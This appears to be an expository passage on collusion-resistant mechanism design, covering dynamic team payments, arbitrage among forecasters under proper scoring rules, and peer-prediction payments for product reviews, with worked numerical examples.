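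In his example, a project costs Green 6 and benefits Blue and Red. Blue and Red each gain 4 if their own type turns out to be high and 1 if it is low, so the project is worthwhile only if both types are high. Before the types are known, Blue and Red each report the current probability that their own type will be high. If both types are high, the project costs Green 6 and gives Red 4, so everyone except Blue loses a total of 2. When Blue lowers its reported probability, it therefore receives 2 times the reduction times Red's previous report, and it pays at the same rate when it raises its reported probability.

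If Blue and Red both alternate between 1 and 0, each receives 2 when it lowers its report from 1 to 0, because the other's previous report was 1. Each then returns to 1 without paying, because the other's previous report was 0. In a team of three, Green pays half of each transfer, or 2 over every two rounds. Blue and Red need not arrange this in advance, because if Blue reports 0, Red can raise its report without paying, and Blue can expect it to do so.

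In a two-round version with even initial odds, Blue and Red earn 1 each if everyone is honest. If both report 0 and then 1, the project always goes ahead and they earn 2.75 each, while Green's expected loss grows from 1.5 to 6.5. A strategy is weakly dominated if it never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Csóka, Liu and colleagues find in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* that the balanced team mechanism may have only inefficient equilibria left after one removes such strategies.

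### Paying the author of each report

Csóka's own mechanism changes both the calculation and the source of the money. The designer chooses a decision policy that maximises expected total surplus, and calculates each member's expected utility under it. It then processes new reports one at a time and recalculates after each one. If member $i$'s report changes member $j$'s expected utility from $Y_j$ to $Y_j'$, member $j$ pays member $i$

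$$Y_j'-Y_j.$$

If the amount is negative, $i$ pays $j$. For example, if Blue's report raises Red's expected utility by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Red pays Blue 15 and Blue pays Green 5. Blue would also receive 10 in total under the balanced team mechanism, but Red and Green would pay 5 each.

If two reports arrive together, the designer can average the payments over both possible orders. Blue and Red would then raise and lower their probabilities at the same price of 1, so alternating between 0 and 1 would earn them nothing.

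A new calculation shows how the payments work over two periods. Members A, B and C are considering a project that would come at a cost of 8 to C. A and B would each get a benefit of either 10 or 2, with equal probability and independently of each other. A learns its benefit in period 1 and B in period 2, and the designer then decides whether to go ahead. The project is worthwhile unless both benefits are 2. Before they start, A and B each pay C 3.5 so that C is willing to take part.

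The members' expected utilities from the project, before any payments, change with the reports as follows:

| Reports so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 | −6 |
| A reports 10 | 10 | 6 | −8 |
| A reports 2 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| A reports 2, B reports 10 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| A reports 2, B reports 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A reports 10, the project is certain to go ahead. That raises B's expected utility by 0.5 and lowers C's by 2, so B pays A 0.5 and A pays C 2. If A reports 2, A pays B 0.5 and C pays A 2.

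In period 2, B's report affects the others only if A reported 2. If B then reports 10, the project goes ahead. A's expected utility rises by 1 and C's falls by 4, so A pays B 1 and B pays C 4. If B reports 2, the designer cancels the project and these payments also reverse. With honest reports, the final payoffs, including the initial payments, are these:

| A's benefit | B's benefit | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
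|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 | 1 |

C has no private information and receives 1 whatever the others report. An honest A receives 5 or −1, depending only on its own benefit. An honest B's payoff also depends on A's report, but A cannot change B's average of 2. B receives 6 or −2 if A reports 10, and 4 or 0 if A reports 2.

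If A and B agree to always report 10, the project goes ahead even when both benefits are 2. This happens a quarter of the time, and the team loses 4 each time. C still receives 1, so the coalition bears the whole loss and its expected payoff falls from 4 to 3.

### Why no coalition can gain

With any number of periods, an honest member's expected payoff stays at its initial level. The proof tracks the member's expected utility plus the payments it has received so far. When someone else's report changes the member's expected utility, a payment cancels the change exactly, whether or not the report is true. When the member reports its own news, the total may rise or fall, but these changes average zero because the designer's earlier calculations already averaged over everything the member might learn.

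Call this guaranteed expected payoff $g_i$. The guarantees add up to the highest expected surplus the team can achieve. If the members outside a coalition $S$ are honest, each still expects at least its guarantee, so the coalition's expected total is at most

$$\sum_i g_i-\sum_{i\notin S}g_i=\sum_{i\in S}g_i,$$

which is what its members would expect from honesty. In the terms of Sun and colleagues' definition of collusion resistance, the bound $B$ on the coalition's gain is zero for coalitions of every size. In the example with values of 1000 and −1, each member's guarantee is 499.75 per round. Two members who always report 1000 would share 999 instead of 999.5.

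The guarantees also rule out a second, less favourable equilibrium. In any Nash equilibrium, each member expects at least its guarantee, since it could otherwise gain by switching to honesty. The members' total expected payoff cannot exceed the sum of the guarantees, so each member expects exactly its guarantee. Csóka and colleagues state this result for a general model and show that it still holds if members take private actions and observe one another's true past types.

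### What the guarantee assumes

The designer must know the correct probabilities at the start. In the three-member example, suppose B's chance of a benefit of 10 is 1/4, but the designer uses 1/2. An honest B then expects 0 if A reports 10 and 1 if A reports 2, instead of 2 in both cases.

A member's news must also be independent of what the others know when they report, given its previous type and the decisions so far. Suppose A's benefit is 10 and A knows in period 1 that B's will be 10 too. A would then do better to report a benefit of 2. The project would still go ahead, but B would be left to compensate C for it, so A would receive 7 instead of 5 and B would receive 4 instead of 6.

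Csóka calls this assumption *momentarily private types*. It is weaker than the balanced team mechanism's assumption, which he interprets as ruling out any way for members to reveal information about their past types. In his model, members may share their past types freely, and each only needs to be able to keep its latest news secret until reporting it. If reports can arrive at any time, this means nobody else can report information about a member's news before that member does.

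Members must also be risk-neutral, and each one's utility must depend only on its own type and decisions and on public information.

### An average payoff with possible losses

Under the ex post conditions that Che and Kim use, outsiders never lose by taking part, but they may earn less. Csóka's mechanism instead protects the honest member's average profit but allows losses in individual cases. In the example, A has a 50% chance of losing 1 and B has a 25% chance of losing 2.

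The guarantee holds ex ante, like the one in the pairwise compensation rule that Safronov describes. If A already knew its benefit was 2, it would expect to lose 1 and would refuse to join. If A learns this only after making the initial payment of 3.5, it does better to continue than to leave with nothing in return.

A coalition can also change an honest member's risk. B's payoff is 4 above or below its average if A reports 10, but only 2 if A reports 2. A risk-averse B would care about that difference even though its average payoff is the same.

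Over a long period, B's gains and losses partly cancel out. If the team considers 100 independent projects of this kind, an honest B expects a total of 200, with a standard deviation of at most 40 whatever A reports. B is very unlikely to lose money overall, but the team must be able to carry B's losses along the way.

### Unknown starting points and teams without money

*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) drops the earlier assumption that the designer knows the initial probabilities. The members first report their own probabilities, and the designer runs the mechanism on those reports, adding fixed payments so that each honest member can still secure a particular average payoff. When the team is allocating a good, this average is called the member's *fair floor*. With equal shares, it is what the member would receive on average if everyone's valuations followed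 the same distribution as its own and the good always went to the member who valued it most.

In one of Csóka's examples, three members compete for a good. The first member's valuation is spread evenly between 2 and 14, the second's between 5 and 11, and the third's is always 8. If honest, they are guaranteed expected payoffs of about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67, for a total of 9.5. The efficient allocation is worth about 9.94 on average. The remaining 0.44 is not guaranteed to anyone, so a coalition may gain by misreporting its probabilities, but it can gain at most 0.44 if the members outside it are honest.

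A team may also be unwilling to use money. Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, studies members who repeatedly bid for a shared resource with a fixed budget of credits. The highest bidder in each round gets the resource and loses the credits it bid. Credits are worth nothing at the end, so the only drawback of winning with a high bid is having fewer credits for later rounds.

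With three members, equal budgets and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, each member can secure an average payoff of nearly 1/4 per round over a long period, compared with 1/6 under a fixed rotation. A member can do this knowing only its own distribution of valuations, even if the other two pool their information and coordinate every bid. When valuations are bounded, the total shortfall from the floor over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so the shortfall per round approaches zero.

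The auction charges winners their own bids to keep an honest member's guarantee closer to its payoff in ordinary competition. When the member loses, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so several rivals have at least as much combined budget left as a single rival would. Under a second-price rule, rivals who outbid the member could also drive up what the winner pays, which would widen the gap between the guarantee and that payoff.

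Without money, the guaranteed payoffs can fall short of the best possible outcome. Csóka proves that no allocation could give every member more than 1.283 times its guaranteed payoff, so any joint improvement is limited.

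## Forecasters who are paid for accuracy and pool their reports

A buyer may never learn a supplier's true cost, but someone who pays for a rain forecast finds out the next day whether it rained. The payer can therefore reward each forecaster for its own accuracy, whatever the others say. A *proper scoring rule* pays for a probability forecast in such a way that the forecaster expects to earn the most by stating its true belief.

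The *quadratic rule*, which Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, pays 1 minus the squared error. Let $x$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, so that a report of $r$ earns $1-(x-r)^2$. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is $b$ expects

$$1-b(1-r)^2-(1-b)r^2=1-b(1-b)-(r-b)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $r=b$. A forecaster with a belief of 0.3 expects to be paid 0.79 for an honest report and 0.75 for a report of 0.5. The rule is *strictly proper*, because every false report lowers the expected payment.

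### A certain gain from agreeing on 0.5

Suppose one forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3 and another believes it is 0.7. If both report honestly and it rains, the first earns 0.51 and the second earns 0.91. If it stays dry, these amounts are reversed, so their total is 1.42 either way. If both report 0.5 instead, each earns 0.75 whatever the weather, for a total of 1.50.

The coalition gains 0.08 for certain, and a side payment can give each member half. If it rains, the forecaster who believed 0.3 pays the other 0.20 and keeps 0.55, instead of the 0.51 an honest report would have earned. If it stays dry, the payment goes the other way. In general, a coalition that reports its average belief gains the sum of its members' squared distances from that average.

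Each member takes a small risk by relying on the other, because a member who secretly reports its true belief expects to earn 0.04 more from the payer. The members therefore need to see each other's reports or let someone else submit them. In the two-supplier auction, by contrast, the higher-cost supplier had nothing to gain by breaking the agreement.

Outsiders are unaffected, because their payments depend only on their own reports. The payer loses the 0.08 and also learns less, since two forecasters who disagree now appear to agree, and it can't tell which of them is more accurate. The average of the two reports is still 0.5, but the payer can't rely on that, because any common report between about 0.462 and 0.538 earns the pair more than honest reports would, whatever the weather.

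### Why separate payments always allow this

French described this kind of collusion in 1985. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call it *arbitrage*. A coalition has an arbitrage opportunity if it can change its reports so that its total payment rises in at least one outcome and falls in none.

Chun and Shachter prove that for any yes-or-no event, every strictly proper rule that scores forecasters separately allows arbitrage whenever the coalition's members disagree. Let $G(p)$ be the expected payment of an honest forecaster with belief $p$. For the quadratic rule, $G(p) = 1-p(1-p)$, which is a U-shaped curve. If the report is fixed, the expected payment as a function of belief is a straight line that touches the curve at that report and lies below it everywhere else.

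In the example, the line for a report of 0.3 falls from 0.91 to 0.51 as the belief rises from 0 to 1, and the line for 0.7 rises from 0.51 to 0.91. Their average is a flat line at 0.71, which lies below the curve throughout. The line for a report of 0.5 is also flat, but it touches the curve, at a height of 0.75. Every strictly proper rule has a curve of this kind. A coalition can always find the report whose line is parallel to the average of its members' lines, and switching to that report brings the same gain in both outcomes.

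The best report to agree on depends on the rule. Under the logarithmic rule, which pays by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, a coalition can use the geometric mean of its members' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Under the spherical rule, another common one, two members who put an event's probability at 0.1 and 0.4 are certain to gain if they both report 0.275, but not if they report their average of 0.25.

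The members can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each forecaster what their own report would have earned, and submits the same pooled report for all of them. The portal keeps the 0.08 and needs no weather information of its own. The forecasters have no reason to misreport, because the portal pays them by a proper rule.

Members who share the gain themselves may have a reason to lie to one another. Chun and Shachter consider a coalition under the quadratic rule that gives each member the payment its stated belief would have earned, plus a share of the gain. Members state their true beliefs in equilibrium if each expects the others' average belief to equal its own. But if the forecaster with belief 0.3 knows that its partner will say 0.7, it does best by claiming a belief of about 0.17, because a wider disagreement increases the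 gain to be shared. The pair would then report 0.43 and earn only 1.36 if it rained, less than if both had been honest.

### Making the total constant

With two forecasters, the payer can remove the opportunity to profit from collusion by paying each its own score minus the other's, plus a constant. Each forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, and the total payment never changes. Che and Kim's fixed total payment to suppliers uses the same idea and has the same weakness when someone is outside the coalition.

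A rule by Kilgour and Gerchak pays each forecaster its own score minus the group's average score, so the payments always add up to zero. Suppose a third forecaster, who believes 0.9, joins the two in the example. When the pair reports 0.5, its combined score rises by 0.08, which raises the group average by about 0.027. The rule deducts that increase from each forecaster's payment. After two deductions, the pair gains about 0.027 in total. The outsider loses the same amount, and its expected profit falls from 0.133 to 0.107. It still does best by taking part honestly, because by its own belief no other report has a higher expected score.

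Chun and Shachter show that any coalition of two or more forecasters can gain in this way, as long as it leaves at least one forecaster out. If many forecasters take part with equal stakes, the expected gain is largest when half of them collude, because the coalition needs both disagreement among its members and outsiders to pay for the gain.

They concluded that a strictly proper mechanism without arbitrage seemed unlikely to exist. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, came close by excluding extreme reports. Let $P$ be the sum of all $n$ reports and $h$ an even number. Forecaster $i$, who reports $p_i$, receives

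$$\Big(P-\frac n2\Big)^h+h(x-p_i)\Big(P-\frac n2\Big)^{h-1}.$$

If every report lies between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, this rule prevents arbitrage when $h$ exceeds $(n+2)/(2\epsilon)$. For five forecasters with reports between 0.1 and 0.9, $h$ must exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about $10^{13}$. The payer can scale payments down, but forecasters whose reports average close to 0.5 then earn almost nothing, however accurate they are. If the pair with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 were the only forecasters, they would receive zero whatever the weather.

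Freeman and colleagues also relax the requirement that every false report lower a forecaster's expected payment. If the payer scores forecasters separately, a proper rule prevents arbitrage only if it offers at most two different bets, such as a prize of 1 for a report on the correct side of 0.5. That gives a forecaster no reason to distinguish 0.6 from 0.9. The payer can instead pay everyone the score of the median report. Honesty is never worse than lying under this rule and sometimes better, but accurate and inaccurate forecasters earn the same. Adding a small median payment to the prize rewards accuracy somewhat and still prevents arbitrage.

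### A payment that rises with other forecasters' errors

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a strictly proper rule that prevents arbitrage for every coalition and every set of reports. A *contract function* is a payment rule that may use everyone's reports as well as the outcome. With $m$ forecasters and $n$ possible outcomes, theirs pays forecaster $i$

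$$s(p_i;j)-(m-1)^2s(\bar p_{-i};j)+\alpha\,\bar p_{-i,j}.$$

Here $j$ is the actual outcome, $s$ is minus the sum of squared errors over all outcomes, and $\bar p_{-i}$ is the average of the other forecasters' reports. The last term is a constant $\alpha$ times the probability of the actual outcome in this average. The constant must be either negative or at least $2(m-1)^2n$.

The rule is easier to follow for rain. Let $e_i$ be the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to the weather that did not occur, and let $E_{-i}$ be the sum of the other forecasters' errors. If $\alpha$ is negative, halving the payment and adding a constant turns it into

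$$R_i=1-e_i^2+E_{-i}^2+kE_{-i},\qquad k=-\frac{\alpha}{2(m-1)}>0.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary quadratic payment. The other terms do not depend on forecaster $i$'s report, so honest reporting is still $i$'s best choice.

The squared terms make a coalition's total depend only on its average report. If $E$ is the sum of everyone's errors, then

$$E_{-i}^2-e_i^2=(E-e_i)^2-e_i^2=E(E-2e_i).$$

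Every member has the same factor $E$, so adding up the members' payments leaves only the sum of their errors. For a coalition of $c$ members with total error $A$, facing outsiders with total error $B$, the payments add up to

$$c+cB^2+kcB+(c-2)A^2+(c-1)(2B+k)A.$$

The term $kE_{-i}$ ensures that any change in the coalition's average forecast lowers its total pay in at least one outcome. Because $k$ is positive and $c$ is at least 2, that total always rises with $A$. If the members raise their average forecast of rain, $A$ rises in dry weather and falls in wet weather, and so does their total pay. Without $k$, a pair could still find an opportunity if every outsider were certain of rain. $B$ would then be zero in wet weather, so the pair could raise its forecasts, lose nothing if it rained and earn more if it stayed dry.

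For the original pair alone, the total is $2+kA$. Honest reports and two reports of 0.5 both give $A=1$ whatever the weather, so with $k=0.1$ the total is 2.1 in every case and the gain of 0.08 disappears.

A new calculation adds the outsider who believes 0.9, again with $k=0.1$:

| Pair's reports | Pair's total if it rains | Pair's total if dry | Outsider if it rains | Outsider if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
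| 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.34 | 5.70 | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.34 | 5.70 | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.04 | 7.60 | 0.99 | 4.39 |

The first two rows are identical, so the pair no longer gains by hiding its disagreement, but it doesn't lose either. A coalition with some other reason to appear unanimous can still do so without losing any reward, as long as its average stays the same.

### What outsiders and the payer give up

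Collusion can affect an outsider's payment here, though it cannot under separate payments. If the pair reports 1 and 1, the outsider's expected payment falls from 2.01 to 1.33. The additions to the quadratic payment are never negative, so the outsider can always expect at least the 0.91 it would earn under the ordinary rule.

An honest forecaster's expected quadratic payment is at least 0.75, whatever the forecaster believes. The payer could therefore deduct up to 0.75 from every payment, and forecasters outside the coalition would still do best by taking part honestly, whatever the coalition reported. However, these outsiders might sometimes owe money.

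The payer pays most when the forecasts are poor. With honest reports, the three forecasters in the table receive 4.43 in total if it rains and 6.99 if it stays dry, compared with 2.41 and 1.61 under separate payments. The largest possible payment to one forecaster is $1+(m-1)^2+k(m-1)$, or 82.9 with ten forecasters and $k=0.1$. A forecaster's own accuracy changes its payment by at most 1, so most of the variation comes from the other forecasters' errors. Payments grow much more slowly than under the rule for bounded reports, but scaling them down still weakens the reward for accuracy.

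### Gains that are likely but not certain

Arbitrage means a gain without risk, but a coalition may accept risk. In the last row of the table, the pair gives up 0.30 if it rains to earn an extra 1.90 if it stays dry. The member who puts the chance of rain at 0.3 expects the pair's total to rise by 1.24, and the member who puts it at 0.7 expects a rise of 0.36. Both therefore want to report that rain is certain instead of reporting their beliefs.

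Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this *expected arbitrage*, meaning that every member expects the coalition's total to be at least as high as under honesty, and at least one expects it to be higher. He shows that members can share the gain if each receives its honest payment plus an equal part of the change in the total. In the example, the two members would then expect to gain 0.62 and 0.18.

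All the rules in Neyman and Roughgarden's class allow expected arbitrage when there are more than two forecasters. Neyman gives an example in which everyone is certain of the same outcome. Suppose there are three forecasters, $k=0.1$, and all are certain that it will rain. If they say so, each expects a payment of 1. If they all report that rain is impossible, each expects 4.2, and the payer is told the opposite of what the forecasters believe. The only reason this is not arbitrage is that lying would earn them less if it stayed dry, which they consider impossible. The agreement needs enforcement, since a member who broke it and reported honestly would expect 5.2.

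Neyman leaves open whether any proper rule prevents expected arbitrage. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to have found one. It pairs forecasters at random and pays each its quadratic score minus its partner's. But the proof considers only colluders who are paired with each other. If two of four forecasters collude, each colluder is paired with an outsider two times in three. In that case, colluders with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 together gain 0.08 by both reporting 0.5, and the outsiders lose the same amount. When the colluders are paired with each other, their total pay is zero whatever they report, so pooling never lowers it.

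## Paying for product feedback that cannot be checked

A review site that pays customers to rate a plumber can't check their ratings against an outcome, the way rain forecasts can be checked against the weather. It can still reward honesty by comparing each customer's report with other customers' reports, an approach called *peer prediction* that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) examines which coalitions this approach can withstand.

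### Paying for a match

In Jurca and Faltings's example, Alice hires a plumber called Bob. Four plumbers in five are good and satisfy 90 per cent of their customers, while the rest are bad and satisfy 15 per cent. The site and all the customers know these figures, but nobody knows which kind of plumber Bob is. Before hiring him, Alice puts her probability of being satisfied at 0.75.

Her own experience changes what she expects other customers to experience. If Bob does good work for her, the chance that he is a good plumber rises to 0.96, and the chance that he satisfies another customer rises to 0.87. If he does bad work, these chances fall to 0.32 and 0.39.

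The site picks another customer's report and pays Alice only if hers matches it. A matching good report earns 1.54 and a matching bad report earns 2.62. If the other customer is honest, Alice expects these payments:

| Alice's experience | She reports good | She reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.87 × 1.54 = 1.34 | 0.13 × 2.62 = 0.34 |
| Bad | 0.39 × 1.54 = 0.60 | 0.61 × 2.62 = 1.60 |

Honesty is better by 1 in both cases, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium. The margin of 1 also outweighs any smaller benefit from lying, such as a discount from Bob in return for a good review. The site can multiply both payments by five to outweigh a benefit of up to 5.

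The payments depend on shared beliefs. After a bad experience, a customer who thought that 95 per cent of plumbers were good would still put the chance that another customer was satisfied at 0.67. She would expect to be paid 1.03 for reporting good and 0.87 for reporting bad, so she would lie.

The site pays about 1.40 per report if everyone is honest, 1.54 if everyone always reports good, and 2.62 if everyone always reports bad. Both ways of lying are also equilibria, because a customer who reports differently matches nobody and earns nothing. These customers need no enforcement or side payments, whereas the colluding forecasters in the previous case had to watch one another. Jurca and Faltings suggest that a public blog post would be enough to coordinate them.

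The site then pays almost twice as much for reports that contain no information. Honest customers also lose their incentive to tell the truth, because if everyone else reports bad, a satisfied customer earns 2.62 by lying and nothing by reporting truthfully.

If the site compares each report with only one other, no choice of payments can stop colluding customers from earning more than honest ones. To make honest reporting worthwhile, the site must pay more for a report that matches than for one that doesn't. The largest payment is therefore for a match, and customers who always give the same report can collect it every time. Honest customers sometimes disagree, so they earn less on average.

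### Rewarding near-agreement

Comparing each report with several others helps only if the site also changes what it rewards. Jurca and Faltings prove that to make honesty an equilibrium at the lowest cost, the site should pay only when all the reports agree. With four customers, it would pay 3.27 per report if all were bad and 1.55 if all were good. Honest reports would then cost the site 1.15 each on average, but customers would still earn more if they all always gave the same report.

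Even a good plumber disappoints one customer in ten, so honest reports should disagree a little. Jurca and Faltings therefore pay a customer most when all but one of the other reports agree with the customer's own. They find the amounts by *linear programming*, a method for minimising a cost subject to linear conditions, and include a condition for each lie a coalition could agree on.

Write 1 for good and 0 for bad, and let $\tau(r,n)$ be the payment for report $r$ when $n$ of the other three customers report good. Let $\Pr[n|o]$ be the probability that $n$ of the other three are satisfied, given the customer's own experience $o$:

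| Own experience | None satisfied | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.418 | 0.230 | 0.117 | 0.236 |
| Good | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.236 | 0.700 |

Two conditions make honesty an equilibrium with a margin of 1:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{3}\Pr[n|1]\big(\tau(1,n)-\tau(0,n)\big)\ge1,\qquad \sum_{n=0}^{3}\Pr[n|0]\big(\tau(0,n)-\tau(1,n)\big)\ge1.$$

Two more give a customer a reason to break ranks when everyone always reports good, or when everyone always reports bad:

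$$\tau(0,3)>\tau(1,3),\qquad \tau(1,0)>\tau(0,0).$$

In the remaining lie, everyone reports the opposite of their experience. To break it, the payments must satisfy at least one of

$$\sum_{n=0}^{3}\Pr[n|0]\big(\tau(0,3-n)-\tau(1,3-n)\big)>0,\qquad \sum_{n=0}^{3}\Pr[n|1]\big(\tau(1,3-n)-\tau(0,3-n)\big)>0.$$

No payment may be negative, because a review site can't fine its customers. The cheapest payments that meet all these conditions, calculated from Jurca and Faltings's formula, are as follows, where $\varepsilon$ is a very small amount:

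| Report | No others report good | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 12.37 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ |
| Good | $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 6.29 | 0 |

If everyone reports good, each now earns nothing, and any one of them could gain $\varepsilon$ by reporting bad. Honest reports cost 1.82 each on average. The site needs at least four reports because it must be able to reward both bad and good reports. It rewards a bad report when at least one of the others is good, and a good report when more of the others are good than in that case but at least one is bad.

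The site can save money by letting the lies remain equilibria as long as they pay less than honesty. Honesty is then *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other equilibrium makes some customers better off and none worse off. Under the corresponding programme, unanimous reports earn just under 1.30, and the average honest payment falls from 1.82 to 1.30.

### Customers who play different parts

The conditions above assume that all colluders follow the same plan. If three customers always report bad and the fourth always reports good, the three earn 12.37 each and the fourth earns only $\varepsilon$. None of the four can gain by changing only their own report, so this is also an equilibrium.

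Jurca and Faltings prove that any payments that encourage honesty have an equilibrium of this kind. There must be some number $n$ for which a good report pays more than a bad one when $n$ others report good. Let $n+1$ customers always report good and the rest always report bad. Those reporting good have no reason to change. If those reporting bad would rather switch, move one of them to the first group and repeat. The process stops at a stable split, or when everyone reports good.

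The site can still make such plans unattractive by paying $\varepsilon$ when all reports agree. The only customer who reports good then earns nothing and would do better to report bad, in which case all four earn $\varepsilon$. With four reports, the only equilibria are honest reporting and the two unanimous lies, always good and always bad, which pay almost nothing.

This works only if the customers can't compensate one another. The plan with one good report pays about 37 in total, or 9.28 each if they share it equally, compared with 1.82 for reporting honestly. Customers who rate many plumbers together could get the same result without paying one another by taking turns as the one who earns nothing. Jurca and Faltings call it trivially impossible to prevent collusion when everyone may collude and make side payments, because the coalition will choose whichever reports pay most in total.

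The payments also work only if customers agree on their plan before they see the plumber's work. If they compare notes afterwards, no payments can make honesty strictly best. Suppose Alice knows that exactly two of the others will report good. Whichever report pays her more then does so whether or not she was satisfied.

### When some customers are certain to be honest

Some customers may be honest on principle or unaware of the collusion. Jurca and Faltings assume that these customers report honestly whatever the coalition does, and that the site can't tell who they are.

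They state that under the four-report payments with $\varepsilon$ for unanimity, one such customer is enough to leave honesty as the only equilibrium for the other three. A direct check contradicts this. If the three always report bad, each receives 12.37 when the honest customer reports good, which happens 75 per cent of the time, so they average about 9.28 each without any side payments. A colluder who reported good instead would earn nothing. The plan is not an equilibrium for all four, because the honest customer would gain by joining in, but this customer is assumed never to do so. The site therefore has to write separate conditions for coalitions that leave someone out.

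When enough customers are honest, the site can aim for a stronger guarantee, under which honesty is each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders report. Jurca and Faltings call this a *dominant equilibrium*, since it still relies on the honest customers. Let $\overline{\Pr}[n|o]$ be the probability that $n$ of these customers report good, and let $c$ be the number of good reports from the other colluders. The condition is

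$$\sum_{n}\overline{\Pr}[n|o]\big(\tau(o,n+c)-\tau(1-o,n+c)\big)\ge1$$

for both experiences $o$ and every possible $c$. With two colluders among four customers, this makes four conditions, and Jurca and Faltings give these payments:

| Report | No others report good | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1.575 | 3.575 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0 | 0 | 2.203 | 0.943 |

A colluder then expects the following:

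| Own experience | Partner's report | Honest report earns | False report earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 1.715 | 0.715 |
| Good | Good | 1.138 | 0.138 |
| Bad | Bad | 1.605 | 0.605 |
| Bad | Good | 1.768 | 0.768 |

If everyone is honest, the average payment is 1.25, only 0.10 more than the site would pay with no protection against collusion.

The guarantee covers colluders who each care only about their own payment and know only their own experience. If the two share their experiences and their earnings, they can still gain slightly by lying. When one is satisfied and the other is not, their expected total payment is 2.03 if they report honestly and 2.05 if both report a bad experience.

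The payments don't protect the honest customers' incentives either. Suppose a rival plumber pays the pair enough to report bad whatever their experience. A satisfied customer outside the pair would then expect 3.32 from reporting bad and nothing from reporting good. Under Che and Kim's mechanism, outsiders still do best by participating honestly when a coalition lies, but here the site has to make sure that the coalition has no reason to lie.

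### The limits at one half and one third

Jurca and Faltings prove (Proposition 4.7) that if more than half of the customers collude, no payments can make honesty a dominant strategy for the colluders. For any one colluder, the others can submit enough reports to cancel out the information in the honest reports.

Take three colluders and one honest customer. If a colluder is satisfied, the honest customer reports good with probability 0.87. Suppose that one of the other two colluders reports good with probability 0.39 and the other always reports bad. If the first colluder is dissatisfied instead, the honest customer reports good with probability 0.39, so let the same partner report good with probability 0.87. The number of good reports then has the same distribution in both cases:

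| Good reports among the other three | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.079 |
| One | 0.581 |
| Two | 0.339 |

A good report must therefore earn the same on average in both cases, and so must a bad one. But dominance requires the good report to pay more than the bad one in the first case and less in the second, which is impossible. The argument works for any number of customers, as long as there are at least as many other colluders as honest customers. The payments for two colluders among four show that a site can sometimes resist a coalition of exactly half the customers.

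To estimate the cost, Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems with between 2 and 20 product types and solved them for groups of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 customers. Making honesty a dominant strategy cost almost nothing extra on average when less than a third of the group colluded. Beyond a third, the cost rose exponentially, and they consider most of the payments required impractical. Payments that resisted the largest coalition allowed by the proposition existed in 99.98 per cent of the problems with 5 customers and 96.3 per cent of those with 25.

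The limit of one half is proven for payments that make honesty a dominant strategy, while the limit of one third comes from average costs in these simulations. In a smaller set of 100 problems, payments with a weaker guarantee, that honesty is the only equilibrium or a Pareto-optimal one, cost less and worked against larger coalitions. But they took much longer to compute, and the solver could not handle more than 15 customers.

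### One person with many accounts

Side payments are easy when one person controls several accounts, known as *sybils*. That person sees every account's experience and cares only about the accounts' total pay. Jurca and Faltings therefore require only that the number of positive reports be correct, whichever accounts they come from.

A single honest report from someone else is enough to make this possible. Suppose Alice controls three of the four accounts. The number of her accounts that had a good experience implies a forecast of the fourth customer's report:

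| Alice's good experiences | Chance that the fourth customer reports good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.155 |
| 1 | 0.337 |
| 2 | 0.858 |
| 3 | 0.899 |

The site sets the payments so that Alice's three accounts together earn a proper score for this forecast. She does best by stating her true forecast, so she submits the correct number of good reports.

The protection is expensive because some of these forecasts are close together. Under the quadratic rule, Alice loses only 0.0017 by claiming three good experiences instead of two. To make honesty pay 1 more than lying, the site would have to multiply the payments by about 600. Smaller payments may suffice, but in Jurca and Faltings's simulations the cost again grew exponentially, this time once the coalition passed one half.

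Payments that resist a large coalition can also fail against a smaller one. Jurca and Faltings acknowledge this but believe that such payments would deter smaller coalitions in practice. In the example, the quadratic payments don't deter even a customer acting alone. If each of the four accounts belongs to a different person, a satisfied customer expects to earn 0.41 more, before the payments are multiplied, by reporting bad than by reporting good. The site must therefore add conditions for every coalition size it wants to resist, including one, and check that payments satisfying all of them exist.

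The best guarantees for each kind of coalition are these:

| Who may collude | Same plan for all, no side payments | Different plans, no side payments | Shared earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Honesty is the only equilibrium | Honesty is Pareto-optimal | None |
| Some, while the rest stay honest | Honesty is the only equilibrium in all simulated problems, with no general proof | Honesty is sometimes dominant, if at most half collude | The coalition's total is highest when its number of good reports is correct |

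All these results concern customers who choose between two reports and don't randomise. The site must also know the probabilities and the size of the coalition.

### Comparing answers across many tasks

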